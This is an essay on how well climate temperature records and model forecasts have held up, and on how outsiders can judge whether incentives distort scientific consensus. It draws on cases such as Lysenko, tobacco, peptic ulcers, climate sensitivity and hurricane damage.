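Satellites avoid the problem of car parks near thermometers. In 1989 Christy and Spencer developed the first global temperature record from satellites, which covers the air from the surface up to about eight kilometres, according to the *Global Temperature Report* (2026) from the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH). The instruments measure microwaves that oxygen emits more strongly as the air warms. For years sceptics used this record to dispute the thermometer readings, because the satellites showed less warming.

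Some of that disagreement came from errors. In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel, of the research company Remote Sensing Systems, pointed out that the satellites were slowly losing height, which created false cooling. They calculated that correcting for this changed the trend from 0.05 °C of cooling per decade to 0.07 °C of warming. The time of day at which the satellites took measurements was also drifting, and in 2005 Wentz and his colleague Carl Mears found that Christy and Spencer's correction for this had the wrong sign in the tropics. Christy and Spencer accepted the criticism, and their trend rose from about 0.09 to 0.12 °C per decade.

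Both errors had hidden warming, as one would expect if two sceptics had looked less hard for mistakes in a result they liked. But later revisions reduced the measured warming. In 2024, for example, Christy and Spencer dropped recent data from an ageing satellite, which lowered the trend from 0.16 to 0.15 °C per decade (UAH, 2024).

The satellite trend is now back at 0.16 °C per decade for January 1979 to May 2026, according to *UAH v6.1 Global Temperature Update for May, 2026* (Spencer, 2026). *Surface Air Temperature Trends, Climate Models vs Observations, 1979-2025* (Spencer, 2026) gives 0.205 °C per decade for both Berkeley Earth's surface record and the British one. Over 47 years, these trends amount to about 0.75 °C of warming in the satellite record and 0.96 °C at the surface.

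The difference matters because, in theory, the lower atmosphere should warm slightly faster than the surface. Remote Sensing Systems uses much of the same satellite data and gets a trend close to the surface one, so at least part of the gap comes from how researchers merge data from different satellites. Nobody has settled which team is right. But the two best-known sceptics in the field, using different instruments, also find that the Earth is warming. Spencer also accepts the greenhouse effect, and in May 2026 he wrote a rebuttal of the theory that air pressure, rather than greenhouse gases, keeps planets warm.

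### How the old forecasts did

In 2020, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues published the most thorough check of academic and government forecasts, *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. They compared 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 with measured temperatures up to 2017, using the two tests that Supran and colleagues later applied to Exxon's projections.

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the measured rate of warming. Four showed too much warming and three too little. When the researchers took account of the actual radiative forcing, 14 of the 17 were consistent. The average skill score was 69% on both tests.

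The correction for forcing matters most for the projections that critics cite. James Hansen's team published three scenarios in 1988, with high (A), middle (B) and low (C) emissions, and called B perhaps the most plausible. Scenario B overestimated the warming by about 54%. The table shows how much of the error in three projections came from overestimating the forcing. I calculated the last column, and the warming figures for Scenario A and the IPCC, from the published results.

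| Projection | Error in warming | Error in forcing | Error in warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | +62% | +97% | −18% |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | +54% | +27% | +21% |
| IPCC 1990 | +37% | +55% | −12% |

For Scenario B, 1.54 / 1.27 is about 1.21, so the model itself was roughly 21% too sensitive. Most of the remaining error came from overestimating future levels of methane and halocarbons, which can't be calculated from the physics of heat. Halocarbons include the refrigerants that countries agreed in 1987 to phase out.

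Correcting a forecast afterwards can lower its score as well as raise it, so the correction is not just a way to rescue forecasts, as a critic may suspect. The score for Hansen's Scenario C fell from 66% to 28%, and the score for a 1970 projection by the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell fell from 91% to 41%. Like Exxon's 1982 graph, several forecasts from the 1970s had got the temperature right partly because two errors cancelled out. The corrected test is the right one for judging the physics, but someone who had used the IPCC's 1990 forecast to plan sea defences would care more about the uncorrected test, in which that forecast was too warm.

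The count of 14 out of 17 is also a little generous, because uncertainty about the actual forcing makes it easier for a model to pass. One of the researchers, Gavin Schmidt, works at the NASA institute that built Hansen's model. But the team put its data and code online and reported the failures. The successful projections from the early 1970s are hard to explain as guesswork, because there was no warming trend to extend and many people then thought the world had been cooling for decades.

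### Models that run too hot

Newer climate models haven't always matched measurements better. In Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, Hausfather found that the models used for the IPCC's 2007 report match the warming since 1970 almost exactly, on average. Those used for the 2013 report warm about 10% too fast, and those used for the 2021 report nearly 25% too fast. Spencer (2020) had estimated the newest models' excess warming since 1979 at 50%, in *CMIP6 Climate Models Producing 50% More Surface Warming than Observations since 1979*.

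The main reason is a group of "hot models" with a climate sensitivity above 5 °C. The IPCC noticed the problem. For its 2021 projections, it combined the models with other evidence instead of using their raw average, and this lowered the projected warming. That choice would be surprising if alarming results brought in money. Hausfather and others have since proposed leaving the hottest models out. The remaining models fit past temperatures well, but this is a weak test because the IPCC partly used past temperatures to decide which models were too hot.

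Spencer's best evidence comes from the air several kilometres above the tropics. In climate models, this air warms faster than the surface because rising moist air releases heat as its water vapour condenses. Spencer (2026), in *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025*, compared warming in 39 models with averages from weather balloons, satellites and reanalyses (which combine many kinds of measurement). All 39 models showed faster warming than any of the three averages. He thinks the models exaggerate how much extra water vapour amplifies warming.

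Schmidt has accused Spencer of poor practice in comparing models with observations, most recently in *Spencer's Shenanigans* (2026). But mainstream researchers accept that there is a gap. In 2022 Stephen Po-Chedley and colleagues reported that models showed about twice as much warming in this layer as satellites did. They estimated that greenhouse gases and other outside influences would have warmed it by 0.25 °C per decade between 1979 and 2014, but that natural variability offset 0.07 °C of this. The margin of error was also 0.07 °C, so variability may explain a good part of the gap or hardly any of it.

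If Spencer is right, the models handle tropical storms badly and may overestimate climate sensitivity. The gap is much weaker evidence about what caused the warming, because a brighter sun should also warm the tropical upper air faster than the surface. The missing warmth is therefore as much of a problem for a solar explanation as for carbon dioxide.

### The latest temperatures

Since about 2011, the older models have tended to project too little warming rather than too much. Hausfather found that the surface warmed by about 0.4 °C per decade between 2011 and 2025, faster than most of the models behind the 2007 and 2013 reports projected. Natural swings probably account for some of this, because the period began with a cool La Niña and ended soon after a warm El Niño. Foster and Rahmstorf tried to remove such influences in a March 2026 study and still found recent warming of about 0.35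 °C per decade, compared with just under 0.2 °C from 1970 to 2015, as reported in *Significant Increase in Global Warming Rate Since 2015, Even with Natural Variability* (Landrigan, Imdieke and Pearson, 2026). In *How robust is our accelerometer?* (Lenssen, 2026), a climate scientist asked what this means for future warming.

October 2026 was 1.80 °C warmer than the 1850–1900 average, and 2026 has about a 97% chance of being the warmest year on record, according to *October 2026 Temperature Update* (Rohde, 2026). In November the world had its first full week of warming above 2 °C, according to *Global Temperatures Surpass 2 Degrees Above Pre-Industrial Levels for First Consecutive Week* (Baddour, 2026).

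But El Niño is also at record strength. Christy and Spencer's satellite temperature reading rose from 0.30 °C above the 1991–2020 average in December 2025 to 0.69 °C in October 2026, according to Watts Up With That?'s *UAH v6.1 Global Temperature Update for October, 2026* (2026). At the long-term warming rate in their data, a rise of that size would take about 24 years.

It is therefore too early to say, as Aris (2026) does in *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, that the hot models were right. Sceptics made a similar mistake when they declared the models wrong because surface warming seemed to slow between 1998 and 2012. Some of that slowdown was natural, some came from a switch from ships to buoys to measure sea temperature, and it soon ended. Hausfather thinks we need a few more years to know how much of the recent acceleration will last.

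### Evidence from outside the field

Over the whole globe, the adjustments that climate scientists make to measured temperatures reduce the long-term warming. This is evidence against the objection that the scientists, who also compile the forecasts, may have adjusted one to fit the other. Sailors once measured sea temperatures by hauling up water in canvas buckets, and the water cooled on the way up. Correcting for this raises the early ocean temperatures and so reduces the warming since then. For land stations in the United States, however, the adjustments increase the warming.

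The satellite record kept by the sceptics Christy and Spencer is a more independent check. It shows warming of 0.16 °C per decade. The academic and government projections that Supran and colleagues compared with Exxon's averaged 0.19 °C per decade, about 19% more. The comparison is rough because the projections were for surface temperatures, but they were much closer to the satellite record than a projection of no warming would have been.

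Other evidence of warming doesn't need a thermometer or a satellite. Shrinking glaciers and rising seas would reveal the warming "even if the thermometer had never been invented," the NOAA scientist Peter Thorne told the *Los Angeles Times*. Some records are older than climate science, so funding for it can't have influenced their early entries. Shinto priests have recorded when Lake Suwa in Japan freezes since 1443. It failed to freeze in only three winters in the first 250 years or so, but in five between 2005 and 2014, although one lake can't represent the planet.

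Ice and glaciers show that the world has warmed, but not why. The cooling of the stratosphere helps identify the cause, because it fits extra carbon dioxide but not a brighter sun. Manabe and Wetherald's model predicted this cooling in 1967, but nobody could check it until satellites had been measuring the stratosphere for years. Government-funded scientists compiled those measurements too, but Christy and Spencer's own record also shows cooling in the lower stratosphere. Damage to the ozone layer caused much of the cooling there, so the layers above it, where carbon dioxide has the larger effect, are a better test.

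## How to tell incentive-driven error from genuine disagreement

People who reject a temperature record may be protecting a conclusion they like, or they may honestly distrust whoever compiled it. The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (2019) that the two can be hard to tell apart, because many experiments that seem to show motivated reasoning can be explained equally well by people wanting the truth but disagreeing about which sources are reliable.

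Suppose Ben and Carla both start out 50% confident that humans are the main cause of the warming. A scientific academy reports that humans are, and then a think tank reports that the cause is mostly natural. Ben believes the think tank is right nine times in ten and the academy only half the time, so he ignores the academy, and the think tank's report lowers his confidence to 10%. Carla believes both are right nine times in ten, so the two reports should cancel out and leave her at 50%. But she wants the cause to be natural, so she finds an excuse to dismiss the academy and ends up at 10% too.

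A pollster couldn't tell them apart. The difference appears only if the think tank publishes a second study, which blames humans:

| | At the start | After the academy's report | After the think tank's report | After its second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 50% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Carla | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |

Ben trusts the think tank whatever it concludes, whereas Carla trusts it only when she likes the answer. Anthony Watts behaved like Carla when he rejected Berkeley Earth's results, but the team had also given him a reason to trust it less by publicizing them before peer review, so even this test can be hard to interpret.

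People's trust in an expert may depend on what they want to hear. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (Anderson, 2011) describes an experiment in which Kahan and colleagues showed people the photographs and excellent credentials of supposed climate authors. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that the author was a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values. When the author called the risk low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second agreed.

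When people doubt the competence of an author who says the risk is high, some of that doubt is probably motivated reasoning. But someone who is already fairly sure that the risk is low also has a reason to doubt the author, just as most of us would doubt a doctor who recommended leeches for a fever. The simulated scientists in O'Connor and Weatherall's work on polarization similarly distrusted colleagues who disagreed with them, although they were modeled as seeking only the better treatment.

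It is therefore very hard to tell from one person's opinions whether incentives have distorted their judgment. How a whole field behaves over many years is more informative, and philosophers have suggested what an outsider should look for.

### What an outsider can check

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that can help a novice choose between experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias and past track records.

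Novices can't check most of the premises in an expert's argument, but they can see whether the experts answer each other. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to, Goldman thinks this is a modest sign that the first knows more. Speed and polish are much weaker signs, because debaters and coached witnesses can learn them.

Anderson gives the example of someone who rejects evolution and says that there are no fossils between one species and another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the first person repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can still see that this isn't a reply. If the first person had said, wrongly, that two of the fossils were reptiles, the listener couldn't have told that this was wrong. The test identifies people who ignore objections, but it doesn't help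 much with a dispute like the one between Spencer and Schmidt over the tropical atmosphere, where both sides answer at length.

Credentials are easier to check, because anyone can look up most of them online. Anderson ranks laypeople at the bottom, followed by scientists in other fields, active researchers, and leaders of the field. But she counts winning major grants as a sign of expertise, and critics who blame incentives think grants are the source of the bias. Her ranking also doesn't rule out the best-known dissenters. Lindzen, for example, ranks near the top because he is a member of the National Academy of Sciences.

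She thought that anyone with a high-school education and a search engine could apply her criteria to climate change, and she tested this herself, starting from Wikipedia. She concluded that there was a consensus of trustworthy experts, and that "denialists" didn't publish their criticisms in peer-reviewed journals. Her conclusion about the consensus has held up well, but the one about denialists was too sweeping, since Lindzen, Christy and Spencer had all published in such journals. One of her marks of irresponsibility, refusing to share data without a good reason, also counts against some mainstream scientists, including those at the Climatic Research Unit who resisted requests for information.

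Outsiders can often find out who pays a particular scientist, but detecting a bias that affects a whole field is much harder. Goldman says researchers might habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to improve their chances of funding, and that novices would struggle both to notice this and to judge a rival's accusation of it. This possibility is close to the weak version of the incentive critique.

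He thinks track records may be the best evidence. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Almost nobody can check it today, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it on the day by looking up. Experts who are repeatedly right about such things must know something that other people don't, particularly when there were too many possible answers for a lucky guess to be likely. Novices can then give some credit to the people those experts trained. But many experts have no track record that an outsider can find.

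### When agreement is evidence

Goldman also warns against simply counting experts, because a guru's blind followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion. When one expert already supports a claim, a second expert's agreement multiplies the odds that it is true by

(chance that the second agrees if the claim is true) / (chance that the second agrees if it is false)

where both chances assume that the first expert has already agreed. A follower who always agrees gives 1 / 1, which changes nothing. So does a colleague who goes along 80% of the time regardless of the truth (0.8 / 0.8). But a colleague who agrees 80% of the time when the claim is true and only 40% of the time when it is false doubles the odds. She can read the first expert's paper and even be influenced by it, provided that she would sometimes catch a mistake.

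In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the principle behind the guru example isn't always true. For instance, a follower who compared several gurus' records before choosing one gives us some information about the chosen guru. Even so, outsiders can rarely estimate the probabilities in the formula. But they can look for people who had both the skill and a reason to catch a mistake, and see whether those people agreed.

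Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, treats the question as a search for the best explanation. Scientists might agree because they know something, but they might also have been lucky, have shared a bias, or have decided to present a united front. He thinks knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold together:

- The scientists mean the same thing by their terms and share standards of evidence.
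- Several kinds of evidence appear to support the same conclusion.
- The people who agree are socially diverse, with different backgrounds, employers and financial ties.

An outsider can check the first condition by reading a survey's questions, such as Myers and colleagues' question about "mostly" human warming. The second is harder to check because experts disagree about how to combine different kinds of evidence, so Miller asks only that the kinds of evidence *appear* to agree.

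Climate science is more diverse in some ways than in others. Its researchers work for governments with very different interests, but if McKitrick is right about the politics of American universities, few of those in the United States are conservatives. Miller reports in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* that the philosopher Jacob Stegenga doubts diversity is essential, because rigorous methods can limit how freely people interpret the evidence.

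Scientists sometimes present a united front when they disagree. In 1956 leading geneticists wrote a National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation that hid their major disagreements about safe doses. According to the historian John Beatty, whose account Miller summarises, they worried that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and they thought the public couldn't cope with uncertainty. An official statement is therefore weaker evidence of what scientists think than a survey they answer individually.

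A few dissenters are normal. If each of 100 scientists independently has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all 100 accept it is only 0.6%, but the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%.

### Six questions to ask

These criteria suggest six questions that an outsider can put to either side of a dispute:

1. Do findings follow the funder? If money decides the answer, scientists with different funders should reach different answers to the same question.
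2. Do people with opposite interests agree? A conclusion that costs someone money or popularity is hard to explain by their incentives.
3. Do independent methods converge? A single motive is unlikely to distort them all by similar amounts.
4. Have the experts recorded risky forecasts? A forecast is risky if it would probably have failed had the theory been wrong.
5. Do they correct errors in both directions? People who check only unwelcome results will mostly make corrections that help their own side.
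6. Can each side say what would change its mind? Carla couldn't have answered this honestly, while Ben could have named the think tank.

No single answer to these questions is decisive. For example, findings might match the funder's interests because companies hire scientists who already agree with them, and a field's corrections might go mostly in one direction because its early estimates were too low. We can test how well the questions work on disputes that have been settled.

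### Lysenko, tobacco and ulcers

| | Lysenko's biology | The tobacco industry's doubts | The acid theory of ulcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did findings follow the funder? | Yes, under threat | Largely | Not clearly |
| Did people with opposite interests agree? | No | No | Few people had an opposite interest |
| Did independent methods converge? | No | Yes, against the industry | They seemed to |
| How did forecasts turn out? | Badly | The industry made few | Treatment worked, but ulcers came back |
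| What corrected the error? | A change of leader | Lawsuits and public pressure | New evidence |

Trofim Lysenko was a Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics and claimed that plants pass on characteristics they acquire from their surroundings. In the summer of 1948 he organised a week-long meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy, of which he was president. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) recounts how Stalin approved the meeting, and how the state intervened directly in the scientific argument and banned research in genetics. Biologists who resisted risked being sent to a labour camp. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's most famous plant geneticist, had already died in prison.

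Political power can therefore produce near-unanimity about something false, as the strong version of the incentive critique requires. But it took arrests and a ban, and most biologists outside Stalin's control went on accepting genetics. Lysenko's forecasts also failed. He had trees planted in dense clusters across the steppe because he believed seedlings of one species wouldn't compete with each other, and most of them died. He lost his power soon after his last patron, Nikita Khrushchev, fell in 1964. Anyone who compares climate science to Lysenko's biology has to explain why scientists hold the same view across countries whose governments disagree.

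Reviews of passive smoking by scientists with tobacco industry ties were far more likely than other reviews to find it harmless. But people inside the industry agreed with its critics that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1958 three British tobacco scientists visited American companies and laboratories, and reported that everyone they had met, with one exception, believed this. Surveys of patients, experiments on mice and studies of lung tissue all supported that conclusion. For decades, tobacco companies kept calling for more research without saying what result would settle the question.

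The statistician Ronald Fisher, a consultant to the tobacco industry, is harder to classify. He suggested that some genes might make people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. He smoked a pipe and accepted the industry's money, so he had obvious reasons to like this idea. But whatever his motives, other scientists could test it by looking at identical twins of whom only one had smoked. A large Nordic study eventually found that the twin who had smoked was about five times as likely to get lung cancer.

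Money explains much less of the mistake about stomach ulcers. According to Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, researchers investigated both stomach acid and bacteria as causes until 1954, and neither theory had won. Then the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria. Most specialists blamed acid for the next 30 years. Palmer's study is the usual explanation, though Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, have reopened the question of how much it mattered.

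In 1984 Barry Marshall, an Australian doctor, drank a culture of the bacteria, developed an inflamed stomach and recovered after taking antibiotics. Patients whose ulcers healed on acid-reducing drugs usually relapsed when they stopped taking them, and trials showed that killing the bacteria prevented most relapses. By 1994 a panel at the US National Institutes of Health had recommended antibiotics. Marshall and his colleague Robin Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

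Miller points out that drug companies had little interest in a cheap, one-off cure for a condition that patients otherwise treated for years. That may have prolonged the mistake but is unlikely to have caused it, because the most profitable acid-reducing drugs came on the market in the late 1970s and 1980s, long after specialists had settled on acid as the cause.

Asking the six questions in 1970 would probably not have revealed the ulcer mistake. Nobody was bullying the specialists, several kinds of evidence seemed to support their view, and the relapses were the only real warning. The questions are therefore better for detecting incentive-driven error than honest error. How the mistakes ended also helps tell them apart. Marshall needed about ten years and some good trials to overturn the acid theory, whereas good evidence made little difference to Lysenko while he had Stalin's support.

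### How sensitive is the climate?

Nic Lewis, an independent British researcher with a background in finance, has argued for years that the IPCC's figures for climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide) are too high. In 2018 he and Curry estimated it from the warming since the late 19th century, using

sensitivity = *F* × Δ*T* / (Δ*F* − Δ*N*)

where *F* is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, Δ*T* is the measured warming, Δ*F* is the change in forcing, and Δ*N* is the extra heat still flowing into the planet, mostly the oceans. Their answer was 1.5 °C, or about 1.7 °C with temperature data that covered the whole globe.

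The main objection concerns where the warming has happened. So far the eastern Pacific and the ocean around Antarctica have warmed less than models expect them to in the long run. While they stay cool they favour low clouds, which reflect sunlight, so the Earth sheds more heat for each degree of warming than it eventually will. Climate scientists call this the pattern effect. A typical correction reduces the heat shed per degree by 0.5 watts per square metre. The table applies it to Lewis and Curry's inputs and to those in the IPCC's 2021 report, which had more warming and less forcing:

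| Inputs | Δ*T* (°C) | Δ*F* | Δ*N* | Sensitivity (°C) | With the pattern effect (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and Curry, 2018 | 0.80 | 2.52 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| IPCC, 2021 | 1.03 | 2.20 | 0.59 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

Both sides use the same equation, and a reader can see which numbers they disagree on. The forcing is uncertain mainly because nobody knows exactly how much sunlight air pollution has reflected. Lewis and Curry also considered changes like the pattern effect, but thought these would raise the estimate only slightly.

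In 2020 Steven Sherwood and 24 colleagues combined evidence from recent warming, studies of how clouds and water vapour behave, and temperatures in the distant past. They concluded that climate sensitivity had a two-in-three chance of being between 2.6 and 3.9 °C. Their review was a big reason the IPCC narrowed its likely range a year later. In 2022 Lewis reworked their calculation with different statistical methods and newer inputs, and got a range of about 1.75 to 2.7 °C. Sherwood and Chris Forest acknowledged in 2024 that researchers still disagree about how to combine the evidence, though they thought the choice might not matter much.

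Other researchers have revised the estimate both up and down. In 2023 James Hansen and colleagues put climate sensitivity at 4.8 °C, based largely on temperatures during the ice ages. In 2024 a team led by Vincent Cooper accounted for the pattern effect in the last ice age and got a likely range of 2.4 to 3.5 °C, mainly by ruling out high values. If funding rewarded alarm above everything else, we would expect researchers to adopt Hansen's figure, but most still favour something near 3 °C.

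The IPCC has also revised its estimate both down and up. Its likely range was 2 to 4.5 °C in 2007, and in 2013 it lowered the bottom to 1.5 °C after several studies of recent warming gave low results, including one that Lewis wrote with a number of IPCC authors. It raised the bottom again in 2021. In 2018 Lewis also found a mistake in a *Nature* paper on how fast the oceans were warming. Its authors acknowledged the mistake within weeks, and the journal later retracted the paper.

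Both sides can also say, at least in principle, what would change their minds. Lewis's estimates will look too low if the eastern Pacific and the seas around Antarctica catch up with the warming elsewhere and the low clouds thin out. If those waters stay cool for many more decades, his critics will have to explain why. Either side may still be favouring the inputs it likes, but its choices are public, so the other side can try different ones.

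Lewis and Curry assume in their calculation that the change in forcing, most of it from human emissions, caused the measured warming, so they aren't challenging the core consensus.

### Has warming made hurricanes more costly?

Hurricanes cause far more damage in the United States than they did a century ago, but far more people now live on the coast and they own more. Researchers therefore estimate what an old storm would cost today, which they call normalising the damage. The usual method is

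damage today = original damage × rise in prices × growth in wealth per person × growth in population

Suppose a storm did $100 million of damage in 1950. If prices have since risen tenfold, wealth per person has tripled and the local population has grown fivefold, the same storm would do about $15 billion of damage now.

In 2018 Weinkle, Pielke and colleagues applied this approach to hurricanes from 1900 to 2017 and found no significant trend. A year later a Danish team led by Aslak Grinsted divided each storm's damage by the value of property per square kilometre in the region to get the area the storm would have had to destroy completely to do that much damage. They found that the most damaging hurricanes had become more frequent, at a rate of 330% per century.

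The researchers were trying to answer nearly the same question, so the methods or the data must explain much of the difference. Pielke says the Danish team used a dataset that mixed two ways of counting losses, with the more recent one giving higher figures. Critics of the standard method say it ignores sturdier buildings. If modern houses suffer a third less damage in the same wind, the method makes old storms look 50% too costly, which could hide a rise. Researchers could test both objections by running the two methods on one agreed set of losses and then adjusting for building standards.

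Pielke's best argument is that the number of hurricanes reaching the US coast hasn't risen since 1900, as the IPCC accepted in 2021. If the storms haven't changed, properly normalised damage shouldn't rise either. But the total could stay level while the worst storms, which do most of the damage, became more common.

This is hard to settle because very destructive hurricanes are rare. Suppose 20 would normally strike in half a century, and warming raises the expected number to 26 in the next. The difference between the two half-centuries would vary by about seven storms through chance alone, so a standard test would detect the increase only about 14% of the time. A finding of "no significant trend" is therefore compatible with either no increase or a real and expensive one.

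This dispute has been more bitter than the one over climate sensitivity. Pielke was among the seven academics whose funding Congressman Grijalva asked about in 2015, and he has accused other researchers of using bad data to suit a political message. Insurers can charge more when people expect more damage, and oil companies benefit when people expect less, so there are interests on both sides. Weinkle's later study of hurricane research couldn't test whether such interests affect findings. None of this shows whether the Danish team's dataset is sound, which someone can check without knowing who paid for it.

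### Can people game the questions?

Anyone who knows what outsiders look for can try to fake it. The organisers of the Oregon Petition, which rejects the consensus on global warming, sent it out with a report formatted like an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, including a false volume number. The petition had 31,072 signers by 2008, but according to Anderson, only about 1,400 claimed a PhD in a climate-related subject. *Scientific American* contacted a sample of 30 of these and found one active climate researcher and six people who said they would no longer sign.

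Whole institutions can be imitated as well. Miller recounts that Goldman objected to a rival theory of scientific knowledge on the grounds that creationists could satisfy it by setting up their own peer-reviewed journals. Mainstream scientists can also create a misleading appearance, as the geneticists did in 1956. Even the test of whether people with opposite interests agree can be abused, because a convert such as Muller attracts more attention than someone who held the view all along.

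*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further, arguing that trying to judge rival experts doesn't reliably give a layperson a better-justified opinion, even when nobody is cheating. This is a strong objection to choosing between two specialists such as Lewis and Sherwood by their credentials and debating performance. A layperson who can't follow their statistics should probably remain unsure which of them is right.

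The possibility of faking is a weaker objection when we ask whether a whole field behaves as if incentives decided its answers, because some signs are much harder to fake than others. A campaign group can buy a petition or a journal cheaply. But it could fake agreement between people with opposite interests only by winning over its opponents, including some who would profit by exposing it. It would need the cooperation of thousands of people in dozens of countries to fake agreement between satellite, thermometer and glacier records.

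Forecasts are hard to fake after the event, but people can still cheat by making many and advertising the best. If 20 people guess at random whether each of the next four years will be warmer or cooler than the one before, there is a 72% chance that at least one of them will get all four right. A single impressive forecast is therefore weak evidence until we know how many others the same people made. This is why it matters that the reviews of Exxon's projections and of academic ones included the failures.
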